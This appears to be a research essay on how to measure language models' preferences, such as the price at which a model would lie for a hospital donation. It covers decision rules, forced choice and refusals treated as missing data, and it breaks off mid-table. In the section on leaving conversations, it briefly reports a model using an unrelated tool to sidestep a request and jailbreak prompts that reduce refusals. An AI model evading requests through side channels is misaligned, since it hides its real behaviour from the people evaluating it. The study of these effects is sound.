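Averaging over the ladder loses the information in the separate levels. Claude Opus 5 chose the change to its circumstances in 41% of the trades against helpfulness, averaged over all levels and framings. A model that always chose it against small gains and never against large ones could have the same average as one that ignored the size of the gain. The average can still help compare models or rank the changes they favour, as Anthropic does for individual changes in the June card for Claude Sonnet 5, but it can't show where an even point is.

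The bounds also depend on whether the model believes the offer. With Anthropic's earlier wording, Claude Opus 5 reasoned that it would refuse to harm users anyway, so it could accept the change to its circumstances without harming them. This made it look willing to accept harm. Anthropic rewrote the question to say that the harm would not otherwise be avoided, and all the models became more averse to it. The second invented model's rejections could instead overstate its aversion to lying. If it doubted that the hospital would receive the $1 million, it was turning down something worth much less, and its price for a lie might be below $1 million.

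## The case for a different decision rule

Researchers who record the second invented model's price as "above $1 million" still assume it has a price. On the fourth view, it may not have one. If the model follows a rule such as "never lie for money", it doesn't weigh honesty against the donation. Researchers should then work out which rule it follows, because an exchange rate would describe a trade-off the model never makes.

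Nearly every formula so far has assumed a compensatory rule, under which enough of one good can make up for the loss of another. People often choose in other ways. *Randomized Algorithms for Lexicographic Inference* (Kohli, Boughanmi and Kohli, 2019) gives the example of shoppers on Amazon, which listed more than 6,000 tablet computers on one day. Few shoppers would weigh up every feature of every tablet. They can instead select a brand, then a screen size, then a price range, which rules out a tablet of the wrong brand however low its price.

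### Four rules on one example

Suppose that an AI model must pick one of three fundraising appeals for the hospital. The appeals that raise more money also mislead more readers:

| Appeal | Readers misled | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1% | $1,000 |
| Moderate | 3% | $10,000 |
| Bold | 5% | $100,000 |

A model with a compensatory rule picks the bold appeal if the extra money outweighs the extra deception. A model with a lexicographic rule decides on the most important attribute alone and looks at the next only to break ties. If misleading fewer readers is most important, it picks the cautious appeal even if the bold one would raise $100 billion.

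A lexicographic semiorder adds a just-noticeable difference to a lexicographic rule. Suppose the model ignores any gap of less than three percentage points in the share of readers misled. It prefers the moderate appeal to the cautious one, because the gap is only two points and the moderate appeal raises more. It prefers the bold appeal to the moderate one for the same reason. But the gap between the cautious and bold appeals is four points, so it prefers the cautious one. These preferences form a cycle, which no utility scale can represent. In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky produced such cycles in some people's choices between gambles.

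In 1972 Tversky proposed another rule, elimination by aspects. An aspect is a feature that an option either has or lacks, and each aspect has a weight. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and eliminates every option without it. This continues until one option is left. Aspects that all the remaining options share make no difference. For two options x and y, the rule gives

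P(x) = W(x, not y) / [W(x, not y) + W(y, not x)]

where W(x, not y) is the total weight of the aspects that x has and y lacks. Take these four aspects:

| Aspect | Weight | Appeals that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Misleads under 2% | 3 | Cautious |
| Misleads under 4% | 3 | Cautious, moderate |
| Raises at least $10,000 | 2 | Moderate, bold |
| Raises at least $100,000 | 2 | Bold |

When the model chooses between cautious and moderate, only the first and third aspects matter, so it picks cautious with probability 3/(3 + 2), or 60%. When all three appeals are available, cautious can win in two ways. The model may pick the first aspect (a probability of 3/10), or it may pick the second (also 3/10) and then prefer cautious to moderate (60%). In total, cautious wins 48% of the time, moderate 24% and bold 28%.

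Adding the bold appeal therefore changes the odds of choosing the cautious appeal over the moderate one from 3:2 to 2:1, whereas a logit model would have kept them the same. The bold appeal takes more choices from the moderate appeal than from the cautious one because the bold and moderate appeals both raise at least $10,000, much as a new red bus takes passengers mainly from a blue bus.

Cut-offs are the last kind of rule. A conjunctive rule rejects any option that fails a minimum standard, such as misleading under 4% of readers. A disjunctive rule accepts any option that is good enough in one respect, such as raising $100,000. Either may leave several options, so the chooser needs a second rule to finish. These are the choices that each rule predicts:

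| Rule | Cautious or moderate | Moderate or bold | Cautious or bold | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic, fewest misled first | Cautious | Moderate | Cautious | Cautious |
| The same, ignoring gaps under 3 points | Moderate | Bold | Cautious | No settled choice |
| Elimination by aspects | Cautious, 60% | Moderate, 60% | Cautious, 60% | Cautious, 48% |
| Under 4% misled, then most money | Moderate | Moderate | Cautious | Moderate |

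Under the lexicographic rule, there is no finite exchange rate between money and honesty. A chooser with a cut-off may trade normally below 4% and not at all above it, so a rate measured on mild deceptions can't be used to predict its choices about serious ones.

Elimination by aspects is the difficult case, because a chooser can follow it and still have an even point. If "involves no lie" has a weight of 1, and donations of at least $100, $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000 have weights of 0.05, 0.20, 0.97 and 4.44, the rule reproduces the first invented model's acceptance rates at all four middle offers. At $10,000, for example, the money aspects add up to 1.22, which gives an acceptance rate of 55% (11 out of 20). The model would never weigh a donation against a lie in a single decision, but an exchange rate would still predict its choices. Kohli and Jedidi (2015), in *Error Theory for Elimination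 by Aspects*, prove that the multinomial logit is a special case of the rule, so a good logit fit can't show that a chooser makes trade-offs.

### Why a strict priority has no utility function

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued utility function can represent a lexicographic order over two continuous goods. The short proof starts by assuming that such a function exists, here for fundraising appeals ranked first by how few readers they mislead and then by how much money they raise.

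At any given percentage of readers misled, an appeal that raises $2 must have a higher utility than one that raises $1, so there is an interval between the two utilities. The intervals for different percentages can't overlap, because an appeal that misleads fewer readers has a higher utility than one that misleads more, however much each raises. Every interval contains a fraction, so each percentage would have a fraction of its own. But there are more percentages on a continuous scale than there are fractions, so the utility function can't exist.

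Giving honesty an infinite value doesn't solve the problem. If every lie has a utility of negative infinity, two lies have the same utility as one, so the utilities can't represent the chooser's preference for telling only one.

The theorem doesn't apply to experiments with a finite list of outcomes. Yee, Dahan and colleagues (2007), in *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference*, note that weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on reproduce a lexicographic order exactly, because each weight exceeds the sum of all the later ones. With 16 aspects, the first weight is 32,768 times the last. A utility model can therefore fit a lexicographic order on any finite list. But the weights depend on how many aspects are on the list, so the ratio between two of them isn't an exchange rate.

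### Searching for the best order

To fit a lexicographic rule, researchers look for the order of priorities that explains the most choices. Suppose that an AI model chooses between plans that may be honest, generous or quick, and answers each of these questions 20 times:

| First plan | Second plan | Picks first | Picks second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Generous | 19 | 1 |
| Honest | Quick | 20 | 0 |
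| Honest | Generous and quick | 18 | 2 |
| Generous | Quick | 14 | 6 |

The order "honest, generous, quick" mispredicts 9 of the 80 answers. Swapping the last two raises this to 17, and each of the other four orders mispredicts at least 43.

Three aspects have only six possible orders, but 16 have about 21 trillion. Yee and colleagues found a way to avoid trying every order. An aspect decides only the pairs that every earlier aspect leaves tied, so the number of errors it adds depends on which aspects come before it but not on their order. In the example, putting honesty first settles three of the four questions with three errors, whichever aspects come next. A program can therefore find the best order for each small group of aspects and use the results to find the best order for larger groups. With 16 aspects, it has 65,536 groups to consider. This took under two seconds per person on a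 laptop that would have needed an estimated 14 years to try every order.

In a test with 339 students who ranked smartphones, the fitted rules correctly predicted the top choice in new sets of four phones 59.7% of the time, compared with 54.9% for a compensatory model. For pairs of phones, the results were nearly equal, at 74.5% and 74.3%. A compensatory model can reproduce a lexicographic order if its weights are extreme enough, so its worse result on top choices suggests that the stricter rule helped by ruling out bad fits.

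The share of people who appear to follow a lexicographic rule depends on how the rule is defined. *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants* (Jedidi and Kohli, 2007) found that two-thirds of people choosing personal computers used some form of lexicographic rule, but only one in five used the standard form.

The shortcut still becomes too slow as the number of aspects grows, since each new aspect doubles the work. Kohli and colleagues instead draw orders of priorities at random. They give every attribute level a utility, add random noise, and sort the levels by the result. They then adjust the utilities until the drawn orders predict as many choices as possible on average. In an experiment on tablet computers, the resulting rules predicted choices substantially better than a logit model. This way of drawing orders is equivalent to elimination by aspects,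 so the method also connects the strict rules with the random one.

### Letting part of the sample follow a rule

Different people may follow different rules. A latent-class model assumes that the sample contains several groups, called classes, and that nobody knows in advance who belongs to which. If p(m) is the share of class m, the likelihood of one person's answers is

L = Σ p(m) × L(answers | class m)

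Each class can have its own decision rule. Jedidi and Kohli, for example, gave each class its own lexicographic order in their work on television sets. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a particular person belongs to each class.

Suppose that half of all AI models never lie for money and that the other half behave like the first invented model, which turned down $10,000 in 45% of trials. A model that turns down $10,000 three times in a row then has a 92% chance of being one that never lies. This figure depends heavily on how the other half behave. If they turned down $10,000 in 95% of trials, the chance would be only 54%. A single acceptance would rule out "never lie", unless the analysis allows for mistakes.

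An ordinary latent-class logit can't represent a class that never picks an option, because its probabilities reach zero only when a coefficient is infinite. In *Partially observable latent class analysis (POLCA)*, Brown, Dickinson and Paskewitz (2016) solve this by listing the options that each class never picks and setting their probabilities to exactly zero. Anyone who picks an excluded option can't belong to that class, but a person who never picks one might not belong either, since someone willing to make trade-offs could give the same answers by chance.

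They applied the method to 275 homeowners in Madison, Wisconsin, who answered nine questions about mosquito control. Each question offered two programmes, paid for by a tax increase of $10 to $200 a year, or neither. An estimated 46% belonged to a class that never chose "neither", and 39% chose according to an ordinary logit. The remaining 15% chose "neither" unless the risk of West Nile virus was high. The model fitted as well as an ordinary latent-class logit with fewer parameters.

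The method also changes which values researchers can report. For the 46%, they can estimate how much one programme is valued relative to another, but not relative to having none. The ordinary model still gave a value, using coefficients that were tending to infinity. Its estimate of the value of a programme against virus-carrying mosquitoes at low risk, relative to one against nuisance mosquitoes, was nine times as high as the other method's.

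However, an excluded option doesn't prove that a homeowner used a non-compensatory rule. Some homeowners may have valued mosquito control at more than $200, in which case a higher tax would have changed their answers. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this but don't try to distinguish between the two explanations.

### Dutch travellers

A large test of these rules strongly supported trade-offs. *Establishing the relevance of non-compensatory choice algorithms from stated choice surveys* (van de Kaa, 2017) uses the answers of 7,147 Dutch travellers to surveys from 1988 and 1997. Each traveller made 12 choices, each between two trips that differed in time and cost. Of the 4,096 possible patterns of answers, 34 accounted for 81% of the travellers.

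A simple weighted sum of time and money explained every choice made by 31% of the travellers. Allowing losses to count for up to two and a half times as much as gains raised this to 67%, and more flexible curves raised it to 78%. The version that explained 67% added only modest flexibility, since it could produce just 29 of the 4,096 patterns.

About 11% of the travellers answered as a lexicographic chooser would, with 9% always taking the fastest trip and 2% always taking the cheapest. But the share who always took the fastest trip rose with income, and extrapolating the trend gave a share of about zero for people with no income. Someone who ignores cost should do so at any income. The share who always took the cheapest trip also rose with free time. Van de Kaa concluded that almost nobody was following a truly lexicographic rule.

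Cut-offs did little better. The surveys offered larger changes in time and cost to people on longer trips, so a traveller who refused any delay above 15 minutes would have met that limit more often on a long trip. Patterns that fit cut-offs should have become more common as the changes grew, but for most of the rules they didn't. Excluding those whose answers a weighted sum could also explain, the 16 cut-off and elimination rules accounted for about 3% of travellers.

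This is good evidence that apparent priorities can come from ordinary trade-offs, but people trade time for money every day. The study also cites research in which some travellers put a lower risk of fatal accidents first and ignored time and cost. An AI model's unwillingness to lie may be more like that priority than like a preference for faster trains.

### One model is not a population

A latent class means something different when all the answers come from one language model. In a survey, the same person answers all 12 questions, so the answers together show which rule that person follows. Researchers usually ask a language model each question in a new conversation, so nothing links one answer to the next. A class with a 30% share then describes 30% of the samples, not 30% of any group of respondents.

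An average over such classes may not describe any of them. Suppose a model follows "never lie" in 30% of samples and the first invented model's curve in the other 70%. Its acceptance rate levels off at 70% and passes one half at a donation of about $24,000. But its price is $7,000 in the samples where it trades, and it has no price in the rest. If "never lie" applied in 60% of samples, acceptance would level off at 40%, so the data as a whole would have no even point.

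The split may come from the prompts. If the model always keeps its honesty under one wording and trades it under another, each class corresponds to a wording, and researchers can report a separate result for each wording. If both behaviours appear under the same wording, the classes are groups of samples. Asking several questions in one conversation would help to show whether a sample follows the same rule throughout, although earlier answers might influence later ones.

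Chawla and colleagues, who found that a single utility scale couldn't explain the choices of seven open-weight models, fitted a mixture of up to five scales. Each answer comes from one scale, drawn at random. On scale k, the probability of choosing item i over item j is

P(i over j) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + exp(−[θ(i) − θ(j)]))

where the θs are the items' scores on that scale and α is the probability that the model flips a coin instead of using them. They added the coin flip because models facing hard ethical questions sometimes state that they are choosing at random. Both α and the scores can differ between scales.

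They compared this mixture with a single Bradley–Terry scale, with and without the coin flip. They divided the pairs of items into five groups and predicted the answers for each group from a fit to the other four. The mixture matched or beat both single-scale versions in most combinations of AI model and task. The reductions in squared error, which they plot without giving an overall number, were largest for dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit and for comparisons of radioactive half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

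The dilemmas give examples of what such scales might mean. In people's answers, the scale with the largest weight, 59%, gave priority to children and pregnant women. Another, with a weight of 26%, gave priority to doctors and executives. One scale was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's answers, and it resembled the largest one for people. DeepSeek-R1 14B had an effective number of 4.89 scales, but this is close to the maximum of five, and in simulations the method became less reliable when there really were five.

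A model can need several scales without having several sets of values. OLMo 3 7B needed 4.86 scales on the question of which city has more people, which has a correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third of the 50 cities on two of its scales and 41st on its main one. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to confusion about particular cities. Confusion could also produce several scales on moral questions, where researchers have nothing like a census to check the answers against.

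These results also don't support a lexicographic rule. Items still have utilities within each scale, and a prior keeps those utilities finite, so an outcome with strict priority over the rest would only get a high score.

Elimination by aspects is a plausible alternative that the comparison left out. Suppose a model chooses a lie for $1,000,000 over honesty half the time, and always chooses a lie for $1,000,001 over a lie for $1,000,000. If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, the model should then choose the lie for $1,000,001 over honesty every time, which is absurd. Elimination by aspects avoids this because the two lies share nearly all their aspects, so the extra dollar decides the choice between them but barely affects the choice against honesty. The characters in the car dilemmas also share features, such as sex, profession and whether they are crossing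 legally. Chawla and colleagues concede that correlated noise could look like several scales, and fitting elimination by aspects to their data would be a useful check.

### Testing rules on new choices

One objection is that, with enough rules to choose from, researchers can explain any set of answers. This is a serious problem for some rules. In the Dutch surveys, 99.9% of travellers gave answers that at least one of the 16 cut-off and elimination rules could partly explain, because the rules left many choices to an unspecified second stage. Elimination by aspects with changing priorities can produce any pattern of answers from one person.

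The objection is much weaker against a strict lexicographic rule. Yee and colleagues calculated that a random ranking of their 32 smartphones had less than one chance in 10¹⁷ of matching any lexicographic order of the 16 aspects. A compensatory model with free weights is more flexible, because it can produce every lexicographic ranking and others too.

Accuracy on held-out choices is a fair way to compare the rules, but it matters which choices researchers hold back. If they hold back a few of the 20 trials at each donation, even a rule that memorises the acceptance rate for each donation will do well. Holding back whole pairs, as Chawla and colleagues did, is a harder test. For a suspected priority, the best test is to hold back the highest offers, where trading and refusing to trade should differ most.

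For the first invented model, a logit predicts the answers to high offers much better than a rule of "never lie" with a constant rate of mistakes. A logit fit to the answers up to $10,000 predicts 17.4 acceptances out of 20 at $100,000 and 19.5 at $1 million, and the actual numbers are 17 and 20. The "never lie" rule treats the 16 acceptances among the first 80 answers as mistakes, a rate of 20%, so it predicts 4 acceptances at each of the higher offers.

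The same test can't settle the second model's case, because "never lie" and a high enough price both predict no acceptances.

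## Does forcing a choice change the estimated preferences?

Removing the option to decline could change a study's results in two ways. Respondents who would have declined now have to pick something, and those who would have answered anyway may compare the options differently when they cannot decline.

Researchers can calculate the limit of the first effect in advance. At $10,000, the third invented model accepted 3 times, turned the offer down 3 times and refused 14 times. If forcing doesn't change those 6 answers, the acceptance rate must be between 3 and 17 out of 20. Over the whole ladder, the price of a lie would be about $260 if every refusal became an acceptance, whereas counting refusals as rejections left no usable price. For a model that refuses 2% of the time, forcing could change the acceptance rate by at most two percentage points.

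### What people will pay

Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, surveyed 781 Dutch patients with type 2 diabetes. They asked the patients to imagine that their doctor had advised them to join a year-long lifestyle programme. Each question described two programmes, which differed in diet plan, exercise plan, type of consultation, expected weight loss and price (€75 to €225 a year). Every patient answered the same nine questions twice, once with "none" as a third answer and once without it. Some patients started with one version and some with the other.

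Patients made heavy use of "none". On average 46% chose it, and 21.6% chose it all nine times. Even so, the forced and unforced answers put the features of a programme in the same order of importance, with price first and weight loss second. The values in euros moved more (95% intervals in brackets):

| Change in the programme | Value per year, forced | Value per year, with "none" |
|---|---|---|
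| General instead of flexible exercise plan | €44 (30 to 59) | €19 (14 to 25) |
| Individual consultations instead of groups of ten | €114 (68 to 159) | €134 (100 to 168) |
| Ten more kilograms of weight loss | €77 (57 to 98) | €98 (70 to 126) |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. It is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with three comparisons. The other two values are 18% and 27% higher with the opt-out, but the intervals are too wide to show whether forcing a choice changed them.

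The coefficients that Veldwijk and colleagues published help show which estimates changed. Patients could get a flexible exercise plan based on their own ideas, a general one with example exercises, or an elaborate one that a coach tailored to them. Going from flexible to elaborate was worth about €34 a year in the forced answers and €35 in the unforced ones, but forcing a choice raised the estimated value of the general plan, the middle level. The middle levels of diet plan and consultation also scored slightly higher when patients had to choose, though those differences could be due to chance.

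This fits earlier research that Veldwijk and colleagues cite, in which people who would rather decline either picked at random or took the least extreme option. An AI model that disliked both options might do the same, and its forced answers would then overstate how much it values the milder one. But leaving out the patients who always chose "none" made no notable difference, which counts against this explanation because their forced answers should have been the most reluctant.

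The second effect, on people who would have answered anyway, looks modest here. If every "none" is counted as consistent, patients answered the two versions consistently 93% of the time. Since 46% of the unforced answers were "none", about one in eight of the rest contradicted the forced answer. Some of those contradictions must be the ordinary noise of asking people the same question twice.

Veldwijk and colleagues also argue that their data violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, the property that makes it harmless to drop opt-outs. In 13 of their 18 questions, the percentage of patients who moved to "none" from the first programme differed by more than five points from the percentage who moved from the second. If these are percentages of all patients, the evidence is weak, because under independence each programme loses patients in proportion to its original share. For example,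 if a forced choice splits 60 to 40 and 46% of people then choose "none", the two programmes should lose 28 and 18 points, a difference of ten. The changed value of the general plan is a better reason to doubt independence.

### Extra reading and different exits

Adding "none" to a question also gives people a third option to consider, and the extra work might change their answers. *The effect of forced choice with constant choice experiment complexity* (Penn, Hu and Cox, 2019) avoided this problem in a survey about visits to Hawaiian beaches by using a dual-response design, which made the forced and unforced choices equally complex. Willingness to pay still differed between the two, and a joint test rejected the hypothesis that they had the same coefficients. In a 2014 conference version, Penn and colleagues estimated willingness to pay directly in money units, so the difference is less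 likely to have come from unstable ratios.

This is good evidence that complexity isn't the whole explanation. But a joint test can reject equality because of one coefficient, as with the Dutch exercise plans, and in a large enough sample it will detect changes too small to matter.

The option not to choose also has to be meaningful to respondents. In *Designing Unforced Choice Experiments to Inform Health Care Decision Making*, Determann, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues (2019) divided 3,189 Dutch people among different versions of a survey about personal health records. For a market in which nobody has a record yet, they compared an opt-out with "neither". For a market in which people already have one, they tested offering the status quo alongside the opt-out. The format changed both the coefficients and the estimated value of the records to the public. They advise researchers to be wary of "neither"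 and to consider offering the status quo wherever one exists.

One plausible reason is that "neither" is ambiguous. Someone who picks it may want no health record at all, or a better one than the two on offer. In the hospital question, turning down the donation already keeps the status quo, so it would also be unclear what "neither" added.

### Neutral answers and the values of 24 models

Mahajan and colleagues studied how the answer format affects language models, measuring agreement between two rankings instead of exchange rates. They had each model compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract. They also gave it 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system must take one of two actions, and counted each choice as a win for the values behind the chosen action. They then used a rank correlation to measure how well the model's abstract ranking matched its ranking from the dilemmas,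 with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| "Equal" and "depends" offered | Forced | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| "Equal" and "depends" offered | "Equal" and "depends" offered | Near zero or negative for many models |

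They explain the improvement by saying that forced answers mix strong preferences with weak or undecided ones. When a model can answer neutrally if its preference is weak or undecided, the remaining comparisons show its real priorities, which also guide its choices in dilemmas.

How the correlation varied with ability gives some support for this. Among the 16 models with a score on a general capability index, more capable models had better-matching rankings in the second format (a rank correlation of 0.58) but not in the first (−0.2). This pattern would be surprising if neutral answers only removed comparisons at random. The result isn't strong, though, because the ordinary linear correlation in the second format was 0.42, which isn't statistically significant with 16 models.

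### Could keeping the easy pairs explain the gain?

If a model gives neutral answers to close calls, the second format ranks the values using only the easy pairs. An invented example shows how much this could help. Suppose a model has a true order of the 16 values and gives a neutral answer whenever two values are within five places of each other. That removes 65 of the 120 pairs, or 54%, near the bottom of the range that Mahajan and colleagues observed. The effect on the ranking depends on how the model answers those 65 pairs when it has to choose:

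| Forced answers to the 65 closest pairs | Forced ranking's correlation with the true order | Correlation after dropping those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The same letter in both orders | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| One coin flip per pair, repeated in every wording | About 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Always the wrong way round | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Close pairs can distort the ranking only a little, because the 55 distant pairs already determine most of the order. Dropping close pairs can even make the ranking slightly worse, since the top six values then win all their remaining comparisons and tie for first place. At best, dropping coin flips would typically raise the correlation with the dilemmas from around 0.65 to 0.7, and it would be very unlikely to raise the correlation from 0.2 to 0.7.

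A much higher rate of neutral answers would leave more room for improvement. If the 110 closest pairs were coin flips, the forced ranking would have a correlation of only about 0.4 with the true order. But half of the values would then have no decisive comparisons left, and therefore no win rate. Llama 3.1 405B also doesn't seem to give neutral answers that often, since Mahajan and colleagues report that the Llama 3.1 models mostly kept giving decisive answers.

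So the gain for that model probably has another source. The neutral answers may have removed pairs on which its forced answers followed something irrelevant to the dilemmas, such as which value sounds nobler. This would still support Mahajan and colleagues' claim that forcing distorts the abstract ranking, but the distortion would be systematic rather than a result of weak preferences.

The wording could also be responsible. The forced questions came from an earlier study and included phrasings such as which value is "more important to uphold". For the version with neutral answers, Mahajan and colleagues wrote five new templates, most of which describe the two values as being in conflict. This makes the abstract question more like a dilemma, which might improve the match even if the model still had to choose.

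Chance may also contribute to the jump in correlation. With only 16 values to rank, a correlation of 0.2 has an approximate 95% interval from −0.3 to 0.6, and one of 0.7 has an interval from 0.3 to 0.9. The improvement across many models is therefore more convincing than the size of the jump for any one model.

Two checks would help separate these explanations. The first is to recompute the forced ranking using only the pairs that got decisive answers in the new format. If the correlation rises to 0.7, the selection of pairs explains the gain. The second is to ask the models the reworded questions without the neutral answers, which would show how much the wording alone contributes. Mahajan and colleagues have released their data, so the first check needs no new questions.

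They ran another experiment that bears on whether the second format captures the priorities behind a model's choices. They put each model's ranking from that format into its instructions and told it to follow the ranking in the dilemmas. If the ranking already described how the model chose, this should have improved the match between the ranking and the model's choices, or made little difference. Instead, the match got worse for many models, including the Claude models they tested. A strict list of 16 priorities might interfere with decisions for other reasons, but the result gives little support to the idea that the ranking was guiding the models' choices.

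### When the dilemmas also allow neutral answers

The near-zero correlations in the third format are more likely due to a shortage of data than to models having different values when they can abstain. Some models gave neutral answers to nearly every dilemma, and Mahajan and colleagues excluded a model only if its neutral rate was above 99%. A model could therefore stay in the analysis with about 30 decisive answers out of 3,000, far too few to rank 16 values reliably.

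The dilemmas that still get decisive answers may also be unusual. A model might answer when one action would obviously cause less harm, whichever values the researchers had attached to it. Those wins would reflect the facts of the story more than the model's priorities.

A better test would compare two rankings from the dilemmas themselves, one with forced choices and one with neutral answers allowed. It would use only the dilemmas that the model answers decisively in both formats. If the rankings agree, forcing hasn't changed those answers, and any difference in the full results comes from the dilemmas that the model answers neutrally when allowed.

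### Models that rarely take the way out

*Who Gets the Kidney?* found almost the opposite behaviour when it asked models and people to choose between kidney patients described by age, drinking habits and number of dependants. When it added "flip a coin" as a third answer, people used it in nearly all of the 14 scenarios, but models used it in very few. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, though still much less than people did.

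The researchers then replaced the coin flip with four other answers: that both patients deserved the kidney, that neither did, that the two were too similar, or that the model needed more information. Models rarely chose any of them, though the wording affected how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash did.

By the limit described earlier, replacing these models' neutral answers with forced choices could barely change their estimated preferences. But the rates of neutral answers are low partly because the researchers asked all 14 questions in one conversation, as a person would experience them. A model that has just made several firm decisions may keep making them. When the researchers asked each question in a new conversation, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the coin every time in two scenarios, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B did so in one. Forcing a choice in those scenarios would replace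 every answer.

Training can also change how often a model is indecisive. The researchers fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions that people had made about kidney patients. None of the four had ever flipped a coin before that, but afterwards they did so often. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases that the person had decided, and they made a choice in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. A model's overall rate of indecision can therefore resemble people's without showing which choices the model finds hard.

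### How the form of the exit changes the rate

Letting models leave a conversation is another way to test whether the form of an exit matters. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) gave models three ways to leave: calling a software tool, printing a fixed string of text, or answering a question about whether they wanted to continue. They tested three open models on real conversations between people and ChatGPT models. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the exit.

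Of the 8,319 cases in which Qwen2.5-7B favoured leaving when asked, 22% were mistakes, such as when a user had been asking it to translate or rephrase text and it treated the question about leaving as more text to process. Models also left more often when they were continuing another model's side of a conversation. Correcting for both problems, Ensign and colleagues put the realistic range of leaving rates at 0.06% to 7%, still more than a hundredfold difference.

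The order of the answers could matter even when there was no reason to leave. On 59 neutral requests, Hermes 3 Llama 3.2 3B chose to leave 59% of the time when that answer came first and 11% when it came second. This small model was an outlier. Averaging the two orders, as researchers do for A and B, wouldn't fully solve the problem for other models either, because the size and direction of the effect depend on the subject. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, favoured the first answer on some kinds of request and the second on others.

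Changing the form of the exit changed which requests the models left as well as how many. Changing the wording within one form mostly affected only how many. If two exits differ only in how often a model uses them, and the difference is the same for every subject, the estimated preferences between subjects may still hold. But if models leave one kind of request when given a tool and another kind when asked directly, the answers that remain in the two data sets come from different questions.

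Leaving is also different from refusing. In up to 13% of the real conversations, the model chose to leave without refusing anything. Prompts users had written to get around safety training tended to make two Qwen models refuse less but leave more. A researcher who suppresses refusals to obtain more choices might therefore remove the visible objection without making the model any more willing to take part.

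A model can use a tool to avoid answering even if the tool wasn't designed for that. As a control, Ensign and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a tool that only produced a random word. The model sometimes used it to avoid answering, and wrote in its reasoning that this was a way to sidestep the request. So a model forced to choose may refuse through whatever other output is available, and researchers can miss this if they discard replies that their software can't read.

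### What would reconcile the results

Differences between models explain only some of the disagreement, because Gemma 3 4B behaved differently in the two value studies. It answered "equal" in about 70% of cases in Mahajan and colleagues' experiments, but in the other study it was one of the four open models that, before fine-tuning, never chose to flip a coin to decide who should get a kidney. Something about the questions or the available answers must also have mattered.

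High stakes alone don't explain the difference, because both the kidney choices and many of the AI dilemmas involve serious harm. Whether the questions are abstract or concrete doesn't fully explain it either. Neutral answers were common in the abstract comparisons, where "it depends" is often a sensible reply to a general question about privacy and truthfulness. But some models, such as the 8B version of Mistral 3, also gave neutral answers to nearly all of the concrete dilemmas.

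The details a question specifies may matter more than whether it is concrete. In nine of the 14 kidney scenarios, the patients differed in only one respect, so a model could choose the younger patient or the lighter drinker without making a trade-off. The dilemmas set several values against each other and leave more facts open. The answers that avoid a choice also differ, because a coin flip still gives someone the kidney, whereas "it depends" leaves the case undecided. However, the models also rarely answered that they needed more information about the patients, which suggests that the content of the question matters more than how those answers are worded.

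An experiment could test this by giving Gemma 3 4B the kidney scenarios with "equal" and "depends" as possible answers, and the dilemmas with a coin flip as an option, each in a new conversation. The content of the dilemmas is responsible if their neutral rate stays high, and the wording of the neutral answers is responsible if the high rate shifts to the kidney scenarios. Adding a second and third difference between the patients would then show whether harder trade-offs produce more neutral answers.

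None of these language-model experiments measured an exchange rate with and without a way out, as the Dutch survey did. Researchers could do this for the third invented model by repeating the hospital ladder as a forced choice in new conversations. If the model accepted $10,000 in all 20 trials, it would exceed the limit of 17. A result further outside the limits than sampling noise could explain would show that forcing had changed the answers the model was already willing to give, as well as replacing its refusals.

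## Do refusals depend on the preference being measured?

At $10,000, the third invented model accepted 3 times, turned the offer down 3 times and refused to answer 14 times. If its refusals are unrelated to what it would have chosen, the 6 answers are a small but fair sample, and it would accept about half the time. If it refuses mainly when it would otherwise have accepted, it would accept much more often. The counts fit both explanations, so any estimated price for a lie depends partly on an assumption about the refusals.

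### Three kinds of missing answers

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin sorted missing data into three kinds, according to what makes an observation go missing. For the hospital question, they are:

| Kind | What a missing answer depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing in the question or the answer | A network fault loses one reply in 50 |
| Missing at random | Only things the researchers recorded, such as the donation | The model refuses more often as the donation rises, whichever way it leans |
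| Missing not at random | The choice the model would otherwise have made | At the same donation, the model refuses more often when it would have taken the money |

A refusal that depends on the unseen choice is an informative refusal.

"Missing at random" is a confusing name because the refusals can follow a strong pattern. The third model could refuse 20% of the time at $10 and 95% of the time at $1 million and still fit the definition. Researchers could then drop the refusals at each donation separately, but pooling the answers across donations would mislead them. Of the model's 50 answers, 20% are acceptances, while the average of its acceptance rates at the six donations is 42%. The pooled figure is lower because the model refused most often at the donations it seemed most willing to accept. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*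 (2025) gives a method for estimating averages from incomplete evaluations, on the assumption that the data are missing at random.

It isn't obvious which kind of missing data a safety refusal is. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, simulated all three kinds to test a way of scoring models on benchmarks. They listed safety refusals, along with network delays and rate limits, as examples of data missing completely at random. But they also gave questions that trigger a model's safety mechanisms as an example of data missing not at random, which they simulated by hiding wrong answers.

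Refusals can depend on the preference being measured, but they don't always. A filter that reads only the question blocks it without knowing what the model would choose. A filter that reads the reply before sending it can block some choices and let others through. If it blocks replies that accept a bribe, the only choices the researchers see will be rejections.

The answers that remain can't show whether refusals are informative. Each row below would produce 3 acceptances, 3 rejections and 14 refusals out of 20, on average:

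| True acceptance rate at $10,000 | How often it answers when it would accept | How often it answers when it would turn the offer down |
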